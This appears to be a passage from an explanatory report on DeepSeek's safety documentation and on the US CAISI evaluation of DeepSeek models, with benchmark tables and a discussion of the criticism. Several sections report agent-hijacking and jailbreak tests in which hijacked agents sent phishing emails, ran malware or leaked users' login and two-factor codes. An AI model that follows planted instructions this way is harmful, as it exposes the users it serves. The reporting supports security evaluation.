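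DeepSeek published more formal model cards in April 2026. Its *Transparency* page listed V4 and V3.2 in late April, but not Terminus. The V4 card (DeepSeek, 2026) and the V3.2 card have fields for architecture, licence, intended uses, required hardware and training data. These closely resemble the fields in the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though DeepSeek does not mention the code. DeepSeek reports no safety tests in either card. The intended use is "everyday use", with question answering and general agent tasks as examples. For people who download the weights, the acceptable-use entry contains only a reference to the MIT licence.

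DeepSeek took much of the newer cards' text on training data almost word for word from the September 2025 disclosure. It left out the sentence about specialised safety data and the passage about filtering hate speech and violence.

The API change log for 2026 follows the same pattern. For V4.1-Flash in September, DeepSeek listed scores of 88.1 on CyberGym and 15.3 on ExploitGym, which measure skill at finding or exploiting software flaws. It presented them as achievements, alongside ordinary coding scores. In a safety report, the same scores could help show whether the model needs extra safeguards, but the entry doesn't discuss this.

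On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek added an optional safety check to the API. When a developer turns it on, DeepSeek reviews the input and output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Unlike the filter in the R1 report, the check does not appear to depend on a keyword match in the user's query. DeepSeek calls it "basic risk control" and gives no figures on how well it works. It tells developers of public services to enable the check and meet their duties on content review, model registration and AI labelling.

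DeepSeek introduced the check as one of several features of its own app that it was opening to developers. Programs that used Terminus through the API in September 2025 may therefore have run without an equivalent filter. The check is available only through DeepSeek's service, so people who run downloaded weights still have to supply their own.

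## The US government evaluation published eight days later

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but Terminus was not among them. CAISI is the AI testing body within NIST, the standards institute of the US Department of Commerce. It is the government's main point of contact for AI companies on testing and best practice, and it develops evaluation methods with other agencies, including the defence and intelligence services. NIST also lists commercial duties for the centre, including guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

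CAISI conducted the evaluation under America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. The plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its findings. CAISI must also assess how widely foreign AI has spread and whether it brings security weaknesses or "malign foreign influence". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against US frontier models.

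### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's press release for the report. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

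*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's API. The results therefore apply to the models without DeepSeek's risk control system.

CAISI reprinted many of the performance scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All of these scores are percentages of tasks solved.

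| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Security competition puzzles | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
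| GPQA | Doctoral-level science | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model on all eight benchmarks, by a wide margin in cybersecurity and by about one point on MMLU-Pro. But it beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and, narrowly, on GPQA. It also beat gpt-oss, the one American model with open weights, on six of the eight.

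In the press release, NIST says the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cybersecurity. This is a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a gap of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more.

DeepSeek had reported 66.0 for V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points above CAISI's figure. CAISI has since noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. On MMLU-Pro, CAISI gave V3.1 a higher score than DeepSeek did (89.0 versus 84.8), so CAISI's scores were not consistently lower than DeepSeek's.

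CAISI compared the cost of V3.1 with that of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of roughly similar ability. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar results across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI measured the cost of completing tasks, so a model with a low price per token could still cost more overall if it used more tokens or needed more attempts.

### Security and political narratives

DeepSeek did much worse on security. In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave agents a user's task in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on the US frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on the user's login details.

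The 12-fold figure is for R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model. Press accounts of the full report give some figures for other DeepSeek models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading US model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models. These rates are more informative than the 12-fold ratio, which could describe 12% against 1% or 48% against 4%.

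CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong gives a range of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek without saying which models it covers. Since CAISI ranked R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, V3.1 presumably responded to at least 94%.

In its last group of tests, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted how often the answers repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models, as Ticong reports. No DeepSeek filter was running, so this behaviour comes from the weights and is present in any downloaded copy. In December 2025 CAISI described R1-0528, rather than V3.1, as the most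 censored Chinese model it had tested.

### Why CAISI did not test Terminus

DeepSeek released Terminus on 22 September and V3.2-Exp on 29 September, and CAISI published its report on 30 September. The newest DeepSeek model in the report was therefore already two versions behind, although DeepSeek had released it only 40 days earlier.

Users' complaints about stray characters were reason enough for DeepSeek to release an update. The only evidence that it timed the release to blunt the report is that the dates are close. DeepSeek would have needed to know when the report was coming, and nothing suggests that it did. It also said nothing about security when it released Terminus, which made the update a poor answer to a security evaluation.

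CAISI's usual pace is a simpler explanation for the absence of Terminus than the suspicion that CAISI left it out on purpose. CryptoRank noted that the evaluation omitted DeepSeek's newest versions but offered no motive. In 2026, CAISI took 22 days from the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to complete an assessment, and in 2025 it published its Kimi K2 Thinking results 36 days after that model's release. The evaluation that omitted Terminus covered seven models and was published eight days after Terminus came out. It also includes usage figures for V3.1's first four weeks, which ended around 18 September, so CAISI was already finishing its work when Terminus appeared.

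CAISI did not add Terminus to the evaluation later. The press release, which NIST updated in November 2025, still names the same three DeepSeek models. In December, CAISI again used V3.1 as the main DeepSeek model for comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking, which looks more like reusing existing results than avoiding Terminus.

The missing versions mattered most for the cost finding. With V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek cut its API prices by at least half. If CAISI's calculation used the September prices, a task that cost $1.00 with V3.1 cost $0.65 with GPT-5-mini and at most $0.50 with V3.2-Exp, assuming the new model used the same number of tokens. The finding therefore probably went out of date for DeepSeek's own API one day before CAISI published it. It would still have held for Terminus, which had the same prices as V3.1.

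### What the results imply for Terminus

Some of CAISI's findings carry over to Terminus better than others. Terminus has the same architecture as V3.1 and apparently the same base model, so its knowledge and political answers were probably similar. DeepSeek reported a 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. Even if the whole gain were real, adding it to CAISI's score for V3.1 would give about 57%, still below GPT-5 and Opus 4.

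The security results are harder to transfer, because resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking depends heavily on post-training, which is what DeepSeek changed. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) shows how much post-training can matter, with a test of 96 jailbreak prompts on several models that descend from the V3 base. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time against the March 2025 update of V3, 39.6% against R1-0528, 34.4% against V3.1 in non-thinking mode and 25.0% against V3.1 in thinking mode. V3.1 did somewhat better than R1-0528 in this test, the reverse of CAISI's ranking, although the five-point gap in non-thinking mode is small enough to be chance.

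Two later DeepSeek models differ even more. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against V3.2 and 45.3% against V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained for harder reasoning. Without an attack, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. The two models share an architecture, so results for one DeepSeek model can differ greatly from those for a closely related one.

A direct test of Terminus would settle the matter, but no outside safety study appears to name it among the models tested. NVIDIA's page for Terminus lists the testing and evaluation data as "Undisclosed". The closest substitute is V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek says had the same post-training. Promptfoo, a company that sells security tests, tested that model in 39 categories and describes mixed results on a page also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*.

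One large hijacking study might include Terminus. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. One of the models was a DeepSeek V3.1, which could be the August checkpoint or Terminus. Three of the co-authors work at CAISI. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer.

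Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The easiest model to hijack was therefore an American one, not DeepSeek's. These rates are not comparable with V3.1's 48% in CAISI's tests, because they count every attempt, including failed drafts, and the competitors chose which models to attack. Dziemian and colleagues also switched off thinking for most models, including DeepSeek's.

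Terminus was probably also much easier to hijack and jailbreak than the leading US models, though the size of the gap is unknown. V3.1 was so far behind them that ordinary variation between checkpoints is unlikely to have closed the gap, and DeepSeek reported no work aimed at closing it.

### Criticism of the evaluation

The press release was open to charges of bias. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the results would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

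The most detailed criticism comes from Hartford, a developer of open models, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argues that it serves American companies whose business DeepSeek threatens. Hartford also discloses making models that don't refuse requests.

Lutnick's summary overstates the results. A model that beats Opus 4 in mathematics and OpenAI's open-weight model on most of the reprinted benchmarks is not far behind everywhere. But his framing does not change the measurements, and CAISI has since published findings that favour Chinese models, which an office producing propaganda would be unlikely to do.

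Hartford's stronger point is that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or of weights that send data to China. Someone who runs the model on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. Hijacking is a separate danger, though, because an agent with access to the user's mailbox can follow a third party's planted instructions wherever the model runs.

Hartford also objects that CAISI compared DeepSeek with closed American models and left out open ones such as Meta's Llama or Mistral, making a general weakness of open models look like a Chinese one. The selection was narrow, but it included one open American model, gpt-oss. CAISI found that this model matched or exceeded all three DeepSeek models in resisting hijacking and, unlike them, did not help with most malicious requests under the jailbreak. Open weights alone therefore don't explain DeepSeek's results, although one model can't show how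 open models behave in general. The complaint that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks is fair, but keeping them private prevents developers from training on the questions.

Testing bare weights also raises a fairness problem. In DeepSeek's own tests of R1, its filter stopped most unsafe answers to jailbreaks, so people using DeepSeek's app may have had far more protection than CAISI's 94% suggests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges the issue, warning that tests through developers' APIs could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

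Many people, though, use the weights without DeepSeek's filter. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and other companies host the models without the filter. The filter would probably do little against hijacking anyway, because it checks only the user's query for keywords, and in a hijacking that query is harmless. The objection therefore weakens the jailbreak result for people who use DeepSeek's own app, but mostly doesn't affect the hijacking result.

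### CAISI's evaluations in 2026

CAISI returned to DeepSeek in spring 2026 with an evaluation of V4 Pro. To compare models across different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

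$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Some of them were not public, and V4 Pro did comparatively badly on those. For example, it scored 44% on a test of rewriting programs in other languages, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

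CAISI's later evaluation of V4 Pro reversed the 2025 cost finding. V4 Pro was cheaper than the American reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published no security results in that evaluation.

CAISI did test security in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks in CAISI's set worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to the model eventually succeeded, but they took more attempts than against other open models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused CAISI's practical exploit-development tasks. CAISI (2026) judged the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated, which appear to include V4 Pro.

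Other researchers have published figures for V4 Pro itself, and the results depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses a fixed set of attacks, V4 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests asked plainly, although jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate across all the models tested from 11.1% to 18.7%. But *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers using DeepSeek's official API got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests.

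*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard hijacking attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an unprotected V4 Pro. A filter called PIGuard stopped that attack completely but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the target still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place. These rates are far below the 48% that CAISI recorded for V3.1 in one of its phishing tests, but the attacks and tasks were different, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek's models have improved.
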